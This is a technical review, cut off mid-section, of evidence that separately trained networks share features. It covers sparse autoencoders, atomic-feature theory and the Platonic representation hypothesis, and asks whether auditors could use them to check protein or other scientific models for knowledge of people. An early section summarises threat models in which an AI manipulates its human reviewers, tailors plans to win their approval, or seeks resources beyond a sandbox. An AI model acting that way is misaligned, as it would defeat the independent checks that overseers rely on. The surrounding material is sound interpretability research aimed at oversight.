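# Shared features across neural networks as a way to interpret models trained only on scientific data

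## What features are, and why auditors want them to be shared

A feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents internally. Separately trained networks sometimes learn the same features, and the claim that they do is called universality. Most of the evidence comes from models of human text and images, whose features people can recognise and name. Other networks learn only from scientific data, such as protein sequences, genomes, molecules, single-cell measurements and crystal structures. If universality extends to these networks, researchers could use the name of a feature in a language model for the same feature in a network trained only on scientific data.

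Without shared features, an auditor of a scientific model has little to go on. A protein model takes in strings of letters that stand for amino acids and returns probabilities for other such letters, so the auditor cannot question it in English. She can find a unit in the network that responds to some sequences and not to others, but to most people those sequences look like noise. Her main question may be whether the model has learned anything about people, which has nothing to do with chemistry.

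A scientific dataset can carry information about the people who chose what went into it. In *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, Blevins and Quigley (2025) linked molecules in ChEMBL, a public database of compounds and their biological effects, to the researchers who reported them. They then trained a classifier to name an author from molecular structure alone. Out of 1,815 prolific authors, its top five guesses included a right one 60% of the time, against 0.15% for guesses based only on how often each author appears. A second model received these author probabilities and the identity of a protein, but no structure, and had to predict whether the molecule acts on the protein. It scored 0.652 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and a model that did see the structure scored 0.656. However, the author probabilities preserved much of the structural information, so the second model may have used structure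 indirectly. The experiment shows that the data contain information about authors, but both classifiers were boosted decision trees, and a neural network might not learn the same things from the data.

### The case for models that know nothing about people

Some safety researchers would like advanced AI systems to know as little about people as possible. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argued for this using the example of a system that designs a city's mass transit. If the system doesn't know what people find convincing, human reviewers' approval of a plan is decent evidence that the plan is good. If it does model people, it may have fitted the plan to win their approval, so the audit is no longer an independent check. They also worried that a small bug could lead a system with an accurate model of human psychology to manipulate people. They admitted that human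 models are hard to avoid, because even an abstract puzzle carries traces of whoever designed it. The ChEMBL result looks like an example of this.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared ways to build powerful systems with the machine learning of the time. In one proposal, STEM AI, developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They then use transparency tools, which are methods for looking inside a network, to check that the model is not reasoning about anything else. In another, microscope AI, developers train a model only to predict some body of data. They use transparency tools to check that it is not pursuing goals of its own, and then to extract what it has learned. People use that knowledge to make decisions, so no AI system has to act. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) is a small recent attempt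 at something similar, using a language model to study the corpus it was trained on.

Hubinger saw weaknesses in both proposals. A STEM AI that reasons only about its scientific sandbox could still build another model that reasons about the world outside it. It also couldn't help with research on aligning AI with people, because that research requires reasoning about people. For microscope AI, he doubted that anyone can cleanly separate prediction from optimisation, since a good enough predictor can also answer questions about which action is best.

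Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued against the strategy in a 2021 conversation with Garrabrant. He agreed that knowledge of people brings a system closer to manipulating them. But human feedback on how a system reasons might make it much safer, and that feedback also teaches it about people, so a developer who keeps information about people out of training gives up a good deal of oversight. Shah also thought a system could learn general reasoning far more easily from humans than through something like evolution. Once systems became vastly more capable, he would fear one trained only on science more than one that had learned from humans, because if it had goals, it would seek resources and could then learn about people quickly. He roughly guessed that human oversight was over a hundred times more likely to work.

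Garrabrant's own reasons had shifted by then. He now stressed that an overseer can distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people more easily than honest thinking about people from manipulative thinking about them, so a developer could forbid human modelling outright. This is a good argument, but it assumes that someone can look inside a physics or protein model and recognise thoughts about people.

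### Activations, superposition and sparse autoencoders

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation, which can be written as a vector h with m entries, one per neuron. Interpreting h one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a neuron doesn't usually stand for one thing. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Neurons are also a poor basis for comparing networks because, as *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) points out, an individual neuron has no canonical counterpart in another model.

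The leading explanation is superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, define as a network's representing more features than it has dimensions. On this picture each feature i has a direction wᵢ in the space of activations, and the activation is a weighted sum:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d, with d larger than m

where fᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input. A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles, so some directions overlap and a reading of one feature picks up a little of the others. The network can live with this interference as long as few features are present at once.

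A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the mixing. It is a small network that researchers train on a large collection of activations from one layer of the model under study. Bricken and colleagues, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, brought the method to language models. It has an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

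ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder turns h into a longer list z, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and each latent owns one column of D, its direction. The decoder adds up these directions, weighted by z, to get ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Training adjusts U, b, D and c to make this loss small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sparsity rule, which penalises latent activity with a weight λ that the researcher chooses, so that the SAE explains each activation with few latents. This penalty also pushes the strengths of the active latents below their proper values. Newer designs avoid this by using other sparsity rules. TopK keeps only the k largest entries of z, and JumpReLU gives each latent a threshold below which it stays at zero.

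Take an invented network whose layer has two neurons, and an SAE with three latents. Their directions are (1, 0) for French text, (0.6, 0.8) for mentions of a dog and (−0.8, −0.6) for program code. The rows of U are (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (−0.8, −0.6), and b and c are zero. A French sentence about a dog produces the activation h = (2.6, 0.8). The encoder computes:

- French: 2.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 2
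- dog: 0.8 × 1.25 = 1
- code: −2.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = −2.56, which ReLU turns into 0

The decoder then adds 2 × (1, 0) and 1 × (0.6, 0.8) and gets (2.6, 0.8) back exactly. Two numbers that meant nothing separately can now be read as "strongly French, some dog". When the network reads a French comment inside a program, with the French and code features both at strength 1, their directions nearly cancel. h is then (0.2, −0.6), and the encoder returns 0.65 for French and 0.2 for code. This is called interference, and it results from fitting three features into two dimensions.

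Real dictionaries are much bigger. Bricken and colleagues took a layer with 512 neurons and trained SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations. The usual measure of success is explained variance, the share of the variation in h that the reconstruction captures:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. A perfect dictionary scores 1, one that always answers with the mean scores 0, and a worse one goes negative. A good score does not mean that the latents are the model's features. Shi and colleagues review a test on synthetic data in which the experimenters knew all 3,200 true directions. Two common kinds of SAE explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the directions had a close match in the dictionary. The difference between a latent, which belongs to the SAE, and a feature, which belongs to the network, therefore has to stay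 in view throughout.

A simpler tool is the probe, a classifier that an auditor trains to read one concept from the activations. Probes generally detect concepts chosen in advance better than SAE latents do. But the auditor needs inputs already labeled for whether they involve the concept, and nobody has protein sequences labeled for deception. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. In a chess-playing network with random, untrained weights, probes still predicted castling rights with a score of 0.89, because much of the answer can be inferred from the move number.

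### How latents get their labels

The latents in a trained dictionary come without labels. To label one, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the latent most strongly, and look for what they have in common. When there are thousands of latents, they use a language model to do the labeling. In *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, a language model reads the top passages and some that activate the latent more weakly, with the activating words marked, and writes a short description. A second language model then gets the description and fourteen unmarked passages, ten chosen at random and four that activate the latent. It predicts which passages activate the latent, and its accuracy is the label's score.

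A label that fits a latent's strongest examples may be wrong about the rest, so *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) describes a stricter procedure. The labelling model saw forty examples, four from each of ten bands of activation strength, and the test used fifty passages that activate the latent and fifty that do not.

Even a carefully made, convincing label is weak evidence that a direction represents anything in the network. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT, an early language model, in which people looked for a common pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated each coordinate or direction. They found a pattern in 80% of the sets for real coordinates of the network and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences. Automated scores have some of the same problem. SAEs whose directions or encoders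 were frozen at random values, or could barely move from them, scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

A label can also fit every example it was based on and still have exceptions. In a dictionary for Gemma 2, a Google language model, one latent fires on words that begin with S but not on "short", because a more specific latent for that word fires instead. An auditor who relied on the first latent as a detector would miss "short" with no warning.

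All of this assumes inputs that a person or a language model can read. Researchers can label some features of scientific models using databases of known biology, but those databases have no entries for intentions, persuasion or trust. That gap makes labels from text models attractive.

### Three strengths of universality

Chris Olah and colleagues defined universality in the 2020 essay *Zoom In* as the claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them into a computation. "Analogous" is vague, and later studies have interpreted it differently. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) finds that the evidence for and against universality differs drastically in what counts as equivalent. Auditors need to distinguish at least three meanings of "analogous".

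The weakest form of sharing is for two latents to have the same firing pattern. Researchers run the same inputs through models A and B, record how strongly one latent in each model activates on each input, and compute the correlation. A high correlation means the two latents respond to the same things, at least on the inputs tested.

A more demanding claim is that the latents point in the same direction. The activation spaces of two networks have different axes and often different sizes, so researchers cannot compare directions immediately. They first fit an activation map, a matrix M and an offset t, so that Mh_A + t comes close to h_B on shared inputs. They then check whether M maps the latent's direction in A onto its partner's direction in B. Even latents that match in direction may not fire on the same inputs. In another synthetic test that Shi and colleagues review, 22 latents matched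 known features almost perfectly in direction, but 2 of them never fired when the feature was present. In a poorly trained dictionary, up to 17 such latents never fired.

The third meaning, which matters most for safety, is that the latents have the same causal role, so changing one in A has the same kind of effect on A's behaviour as changing its partner has in B. Correlation can't establish this, because a network may carry information it never uses. Similar behaviour isn't enough either, because models can compute the same thing differently. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a 2026 study of how language models compare numbers, found a consistent circuit across the Qwen family, in which a few attention heads write the relevant signal. In other families, the same information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. However, *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026) reports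 that a few hundred shared features typically gave 89 to 98% of full-circuit accuracy in both of two vision models. Those were both standard image models, which are much more alike than a text model and a protein model.

### The auditor's inference

Suppose the auditor has a reference model, trained on text or images, with a labelled dictionary, and a target model trained only on proteins. She needs five steps to judge the target model using the reference model's labels, and any one of them can fail even if the others succeed.

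1. *Features recur.* The target model must represent some of the same properties as the reference model. For two language models this is easy to believe. For a model of novels and a model of proteins it is a real question what the common properties would be.

2. *They can be matched.* The auditor must find the pairs, by firing pattern, by an activation map or by training one shared dictionary on both models. These methods normally need shared inputs. A language model can read a string of DNA letters, and Bricken and colleagues found latents for DNA even in their one-layer model. But a latent for deception has no reason to fire on DNA, and a latent that is silent on every shared input gives a correlation nothing to work with. The concepts she cares about most are the hardest to match.

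3. *The label carries over.* A true match can still bring a useless name. "DNA" is informative in a language model, where most text is something else. In a genome model it would be true of every input.

4. *The label holds under intervention.* If she strengthens or removes the latent in the target model, its behaviour should change as the label predicts. Labels are poor guides to this even within one model. In a 2026 test that Shi and colleagues describe, a language model had to pick, from small groups of latents with similar top examples, the one that would steer a given prompt. Its average ranking error was 0.457 when it saw only those examples, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The groups were hard by design, but an auditor will meet hard cases too.

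5. *What fails to match is visible.* A finding that the model has learned nothing about people is an argument from absence, so she must know how much of the model her labels leave out. She can measure the unmatched remainder, the part of the target's activations that the reference or shared dictionary does not reconstruct. Its size may still mislead her. Shi and colleagues discuss an experiment on a language model that split the internal vector for a concept into a small component, with 6 to 7% of the variance, and everything else. Swapping in another concept's small component put that concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the other 93% or so did it in 5%.

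## Theory: when two models should learn the same features

The auditor's first step assumes that a protein model represents some of the same properties as a text model. There are two theoretical reasons to expect this. One comes from the mathematics of which features any good sparse dictionary must contain. The other is the Platonic representation hypothesis, whose proponents expect capable models to represent the same pairs of inputs as similar.

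### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, take the picture of activations as weighted sums of feature directions and make it exact. Their postulate is that for every input x,

f(x) = A z(x)

where f(x) is the activation, the columns of A are N directions of length 1, and z(x) lists the strength of each feature. No strength is negative, and at most K of them are above zero on any input. N can be much larger than the number of neurons.

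A further condition makes it possible to tell from an activation which features are present. For every vector v with at most 2K non-zero entries, the length of Av must be at least a fixed fraction of the length of v. Two different descriptions with K features each differ in at most 2K entries, so A can't turn both into the same activation. The invented two-neuron network with features for French, dogs and code breaks this condition, because any direction in a plane can be built from two others.

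Given the postulate, Peng and colleagues prove that the dictionary is close to unique. Suppose another dictionary also rebuilds every activation exactly and meets the same readability condition. It cannot do this with fewer than K latents per input. If it has N latents and uses at most K at a time, it is the original dictionary with its latents in a different order. If it has fewer than N latents, some input will need at least 2K latents. Larger dictionaries can also meet these conditions, for example by including extra latents that never fire.

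They explain this by analogy with vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every morning could coin one word for the pair. But to describe a tree on its own, he would need that word plus another for the missing pavement, so he would need no fewer words overall.

The theorem holds only if, for every group of K features, there are inputs that activate exactly that group, with strengths so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional spaces contains them all. Each group of K features spans a K-dimensional space, and since a finite number of lower-dimensional spaces can't cover it, one group of rival latents must cover all of it. If the rival also uses K latents at a time, the two spaces are the same. When two groups share exactly one feature, their spaces intersect in a line along that feature's direction. The rival's matching spaces must intersect in the same line, so the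 rival has a latent in that direction too.

A rival with fewer latents than there are features must sometimes use at least 2K of them. The proof is a counting argument that links each feature to the latents the rival needs to rebuild it. If the rival always used fewer than 2K latents, a variant of Hall's marriage theorem would give every feature its own latent, so the rival would need at least as many latents as there are features.

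AI tools completed the proofs and the proof checker Lean verifies them, so the open question is whether trained networks fit the assumptions. Richness is a strong assumption. No collection of texts combines every possible set of topics, and evolution has produced only a tiny fraction of possible protein sequences, so some biological features may always occur together.

### The recovery principle

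In practice nobody knows N, and any real dictionary is probably too small. The more useful theorem is therefore about dictionaries with s latents, where s is less than N. Let pᵢ be the prevalence of feature i, the share of the dictionary's training inputs on which it is active. Rank the features by prevalence, and let T(s) be the sum of the prevalences of every feature below rank s. The recovery principle is that the dictionary finds feature i whenever

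pᵢ ≥ C × T(s)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on s or N. To find a feature means to have a latent that points in nearly the same direction and, above some threshold, fires on nearly the same inputs.

The proof starts from a dictionary made of the s most prevalent features. This dictionary omits only the rarer features, so its error is at most proportional to T(s), and a well-trained dictionary can't do much worse. If feature i's frequency is far larger than that error, the trained dictionary must accurately reconstruct most inputs that contain the feature. When it accurately reconstructs a group of K features, K of its latents must span nearly the same space as those features. We can then identify a single latent from groups that share only feature i, as in the first proof.

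This too holds only if each feature sometimes occurs without each of the others, since otherwise no dictionary could separate them. The dictionary must also use the right number of latents per input and come within a constant factor of the lowest achievable error.

If prevalence falls with the square of the rank, the number of features the theorem guarantees grows only as √s. For 131,072 latents, that is about 360 times an unspecified constant. In simulations with known features, Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered a much larger fraction than the theorem guarantees. This is hard to reconcile with the synthetic test in which two common kinds of SAE found almost none of the true directions. However, those SAEs left a third of the variance unexplained, so they may have been far from the lowest achievable error.

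### Tests on two text models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million of these vectors. They paired latents one to one and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees or less). This threshold is strict because random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

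If the recovery principle holds, latents in a small dictionary should reappear in larger ones. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% of latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron reappeared in all five larger sizes. Many researchers expected less stability, since a new random seed alone changes many latents. The share was lower for bigger dictionaries. With 32,768 latents, it was 48.5% for Gemini and 38.9% for Nemotron.

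In the second test, the researchers varied the text. They trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five mixtures of datasets, including one of Wikipedia-based datasets and one of datasets not built from Wikipedia. Between 26% and 59% of latents had a match in a dictionary trained on another mixture. In the same comparison, at most 15% of principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) matched, with a median of 1%.

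Prevalence also predicted which latents would match. For pairs of mixtures with no datasets in common, each latent's score was the lower of its prevalences in the two mixtures. A randomly chosen matched latent scored higher than a randomly chosen unmatched one 84 to 93% of the time. This is the best evidence for the recovery principle because it tests the mechanism, not just the amount of overlap.

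A third test, on broad and narrow features, examined the theory's implication that a broad latent may break up as a dictionary grows and then return at larger sizes. In the Gemini dictionaries, the best latent for words beginning with "a" caught 96% of "ab" words at size 512, 24% at 2,048 and 95% at 131,072. The dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many latents per input as the largest, so the sparsity limit may have caused it. Small dictionaries also merge features that tend to occur together. One latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary responded to both mathematical transformations and the Transformers film franchise. A protein corpus has different correlations from a text corpus, so its dictionary would probably merge different features.

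These tests changed a dictionary's size or training text but not the embedding model, so the dictionaries in each comparison described the same activation space, where a given feature has only one direction. The 26 to 59% is therefore evidence about how stable dictionaries are, not about whether two models share features.

To cover two models, the theory needs an extra hypothesis. Peng and colleagues speculate that each model has its own directions but the same underlying features, so that f(x) = A z(x) in one and f′(x) = A′ z(x) in the other. They compared the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries, which have 131,072 latents each, and found about 11,000 pairs (8%) whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.7, and 27,000 (21%) with at least 0.5. Their search was approximate, so these counts are minimums. The pairs include latents for trade tariffs, comments in source code and mechanical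 bearings. Both bearing latents also mistakenly fire, though weakly, on a description of the fantasy novel *Bearing an Hourglass*. However, both models were trained on human text, and the comparison ran both on the same 89 million texts.

### A text corpus and a protein corpus

Even if the extra hypothesis is true and a text model and a protein model draw on a common set of features, the recovery principle limits what their dictionaries would share. The table uses made-up prevalences for ten concepts and an ideal dictionary, which finds exactly as many concepts as it has latents, starting with the most prevalent.

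| Concept | Text: prevalence (rank) | Proteins: prevalence (rank) | Both dictionaries have it from size |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's intentions | 40% (1) | 0 | never |
| Repetition | 30% (2) | 35% (3) | 3 |
| Place | 25% (3) | 0 | never |
| Persuasion | 20% (4) | 0 | never |
| Incomplete fragment | 15% (5) | 20% (6) | 6 |
| Metal | 5% (6) | 25% (5) | 6 |
| Virus | 4% (7) | 6% (7) | 7 |
| Bacteria | 3% (8) | 45% (2) | 8 |
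| Membrane | 0.5% (9) | 30% (4) | 9 |
| Helix | 0.2% (10) | 60% (1) | 10 |

With five latents each, the dictionaries share only the concept of repetition. With seven they share four concepts, and with ten they share all seven that occur in proteins. The theorem guarantees less sharing than this. For the five-latent protein dictionary, T(5) is 20% + 6% = 26%, so even if C were 1, metal, at 25%, would fall below the threshold.

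The theory therefore predicts overlap only for concepts that are common in both kinds of data. Intentions and persuasion, which an auditor would most like to find or rule out, are among the most common concepts in text but are absent from protein data. A bigger dictionary doesn't create overlap for these concepts, because a feature that is never active in the protein data has a prevalence of zero at any dictionary size.

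The principle also makes a concept's absence from a dictionary weaker evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because a protein model could represent a rare concept that its dictionary is too small to include. The relevant frequency is the one in the dictionary's training data, so an auditor could in principle train a dictionary on inputs chosen to contain the concept more often. This would be hard to do for persuasion, because the auditor would need protein sequences that involve persuasion.

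A more basic difficulty with "metal" in the table is that the equation with a shared z(x) assumes both models receive the same x, but one receives text and the other receives proteins. In text, "metal" means that a passage mentions metal, while in proteins it might mean that the molecule binds a metal ion. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) offers a way around this. In its framework, a hidden state of the world generates every kind of data, and dictionary methods also assume that this state is sparse. A protein and a written description of it could then count as two views of the same thing, although most sentences have no corresponding protein.

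### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) made the idea of a common hidden state prominent. It proposed that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with training data as the shadows on the wall. The claim is about geometry rather than individual features, so two models agree if they treat the same pairs of inputs as similar.

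Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect convergence. First, fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on a wider variety of tasks have less room to differ. Second, models with more capacity are more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. Third, deep networks favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expected this bias to grow with size, which would keep large models from each finding a different, complicated solution.

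They also proved convergence in an idealised world. Reality there is a series of discrete events, and every kind of data records each event in its own way without losing anything. The models are contrastive learners, which learn to tell observations that occur close together from observations that don't. Under mild conditions the best such model satisfies

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

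where the left side is the similarity of observations a and b, and P(a, b) is the probability that they occur near each other. Pictures of two events and descriptions of the same two events have the same probabilities, so an image model and a text model arrive at the same similarities. The proof needs each kind of data to capture everything, and protein sequences leave out almost everything that people write about.

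For evidence, Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those which solved more tasks were more alike. They then compared language models with vision models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the k other pictures nearest to it according to the vision model, and the k other captions nearest to its caption according to the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours the two lists have in common. Better language models scored higher, but the best score was only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether that was strong or poor alignment.

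### The 2026 challenge and a reply

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argued that this evidence shows much less than people had concluded. The original test used 1,024 pictures and counted the 10 nearest to each one (k = 10) as its neighbours, which is about 1% of the set. In such a small set, two models may agree on a neighbour because there is nothing closer. With millions of pictures, they can pick different neighbours for the same car. A vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make.

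When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the set from 1,024 pairs to 15 million and kept k at 10, the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This is still far above chance, but the two lists of ten neighbours share only about 0.08 neighbours on average. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger sets. When k grew in proportion to the set, the agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. They concluded that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

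Longer captions didn't close the gap. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. It levelled off at 51 to 58% of the agreement between vision models on a measure that ranks all the distances, and reached 83 to 92% on a measure dominated by the main directions of variation. The tendency for agreement to rise with language models' capability has also weakened. In recent models, the rise continued partly when the researchers measured capability by two older language benchmarks, but not when they used reasoning and knowledge benchmarks.

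Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) replied that October in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They proved that with a fixed k, a larger set compares the models over shorter distances, so the score falls at least partly because the scale changes. On their account, the two studies applied tests of different strength and both results can be right. This explains the lower score but does little to show that the models agree on fine detail. Koepke and colleagues had already described the larger set as a finer test, and models of the same kind passed it.

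The reply answers an earlier criticism better, the one made in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026). That paper corrected similarity scores for the agreement that randomly paired inputs produce. After the correction, agreement on near neighbours still rose with model size, but the rise in global similarity largely vanished. Shi, Han and colleagues traced this loss to a possible artefact. Each score was the maximum over all pairs of layers, and the chance level of that maximum can grow with model size. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When the layers were fixed in advance, the global trend kept its direction, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

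*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) shows that two models may place the same inputs near each other but at different distances. Shi, Han and colleagues proved, in a simple setting, that two contrastive learners with different objectives can rank all distances in the same order while one learner's distances are a nonlinear function of the other's. This matters for carrying labels from one model to another, because in that case a linear map generally can't turn one model's activations into the other's, even though both have learned the same relations.

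The measurements in this dispute come mostly from photographs that people took and captions that people wrote. Huh and colleagues limited their argument to systems that must do well on many tasks, and they said a predictor of protein structure might not converge with other models. They did count filling in missing parts of an input as many tasks at once, so their argument may partly apply to a protein model trained that way. But because such a model learns from protein data, it could come to resemble other protein models without resembling a model of text.

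## Comparing models that differ only in seed, size or version

Shared features should be easiest to find between models that learn from the same kind of data. Many studies therefore compare language models that differ only in their random seed, larger and smaller models from one family, or successive versions of a model. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as a network's initial weights. These comparisons are not evidence about protein models, but a method that can't match features between two nearly identical language models has little chance of matching them between a language model and a protein model.

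The most common method starts with a finished dictionary for each model and pairs latents by their firing patterns on the same text. If a latent in model A has strengths a₁, a₂, … on successive tokens (words or parts of words) and a latent in model B has strengths b₁, b₂, …, their correlation is

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √[Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(bₜ − b̄)²]

where ā and b̄ are the averages. Each latent in A then gets the latent in B with the highest r as its partner. Strengths of 0, 3, 0, 1 and 0, 6, 0, 2 give r = 1, because only the pattern counts. However, two latents that fire just once each, on the same token by accident, also give r = 1, and the best of thousands of candidates can look good by chance. Researchers therefore repeat their measurements with random pairings, which keep the same latents but scramble the partners.

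### Two dictionaries for one model

A latent in model A may have no match in model B because B doesn't represent the feature or because B's dictionary missed it. To measure how often dictionaries miss features, researchers can train two SAEs on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) gave their SAEs the same data in the same order and changed only the seed for the initial weights.

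Both dictionaries then describe the same activation space, so Paulo and Belrose could compare directions instead of firing patterns. They used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard matching procedure, to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoders and once for the decoders. A latent counted as shared only if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

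For one layer of Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared only 30% of their latents. For Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model, two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents shared 42%. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these latents had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865, but the latent matched to it in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. An auditor with only the second dictionary might not have learned that the model represents such citations.

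Other researchers have found very different amounts of overlap. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) includes a comparison of latents by firing pattern in a tiny model trained on children's stories. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which studies how deleting some of a model's weights affects latents, also reports the overlap between seeds for intact models.

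| Source | Model | What counts as a match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | same partner in encoder and decoder, both cosines at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | same | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | decoder cosine at least 0.7 | about 75% |
| *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* | TinyStories-1M | activation correlation at least 0.7 | 29–31% |
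| *How Pruning Reshapes Features* | Gemma 3, Llama | each is the other's nearest neighbour, cosine at least 0.7 | 2.7%, 2.3% |

Differences in setup explain some of the spread. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoders, which is an easier test, and their dictionaries had about 16,000 latents. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less. The results for Gemma 3 and Llama are harder to explain. The nearest-neighbour rule is strict, but Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, tried more than one way of assigning partners and got nearly the same matches.

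Short training may be part of the reason. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes SAEs for a small transformer that had learned arithmetic modulo 113. Their reconstructions stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, when decoders from different seeds were still no more alike than random dictionaries. The decoders kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 passes. Stopping when the loss levels off could therefore produce a good reconstruction but a dictionary that another seed won't reproduce.

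Overlap also depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between TopK SAEs than between ReLU SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty, even at the same sparsity. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the same pattern for GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, with about 60 latents active per token. Between 75 and 84% of the ReLU latents recurred across seeds, compared with 46 to 63% of the TopK latents. This difference helps explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used ReLU and smaller dictionaries, found more than 90% overlap. But a reproducible dictionary isn't necessarily accurate, since two SAEs can have the same errors.

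The text used to train the SAE may matter more than any of this. The forum post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* describes SAEs for GPT-2 small that differed in one setting at a time. When only the seed changed, 55 to 83% of latents matched, compared with 6 to 29% when only the training text changed. The lowest figure came from comparing an SAE trained on simple children's stories with one trained on broad web text. Researchers who compare two models should therefore train both SAEs on the same inputs where they can, though this is mostly impossible when one model takes text and the other takes protein sequences.

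Gerasimov and colleagues also found that most latents reappeared in either nearly all of the 96 SAEs or almost none. The unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. The unstable latents' labels were also more often about fragments of words. Removing these latents did little harm to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones.

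Although the directions of individual unstable latents changed from seed to seed, together these latents covered much the same subspace, so they weren't just noise. This seems similar to describing positions on the same map with different pairs of axes. An auditor might therefore find matching groups of latents even where single latents have no match.

Cosine similarity between latents' directions is also an imperfect guide to which latents matter. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study of image models, selected latents by testing their effect on the model's output. In most SAEs, the latents that passed this test with their matches in all four other SAEs reconstructed more variance than an equal number chosen for high cosine similarity.

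If two dictionaries for the same model share only 30% of their latents, then an overlap of 20% between dictionaries for two different models would be high. Without the same-model figure, we can't tell how much of the mismatch comes from the models and how much from the dictionaries.

### Matching latents across language models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, expected many latents to have no partner. They asked whether the latents that do have partners are arranged in the same way in both models. Their main comparisons were:

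- Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m, which differ in size
- Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B, two versions of a Google model
- Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B, which differ in size
- Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B, which differ in version and in whether Meta had tuned them to follow instructions

The two models in each pair split text into the same tokens, so their activations could be correlated token by token. The researchers ran between 10,000 and 30,000 tokens of web text through each pair and matched every latent with its most highly correlated partner in the other model. They then dropped latents that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces, line breaks or padding, and kept a pair of latents only if the two shared at least one word among their five strongest tokens. They also removed cases where several latents had the same partner. About 10 to 30% of the latent pairs remained after this filtering,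 but only 7% did for Llama.

Lan and colleagues compared the latents' decoder directions for the remaining pairs. The two models have different axes, so the researchers used two measures that don't change when one set of directions rotates.

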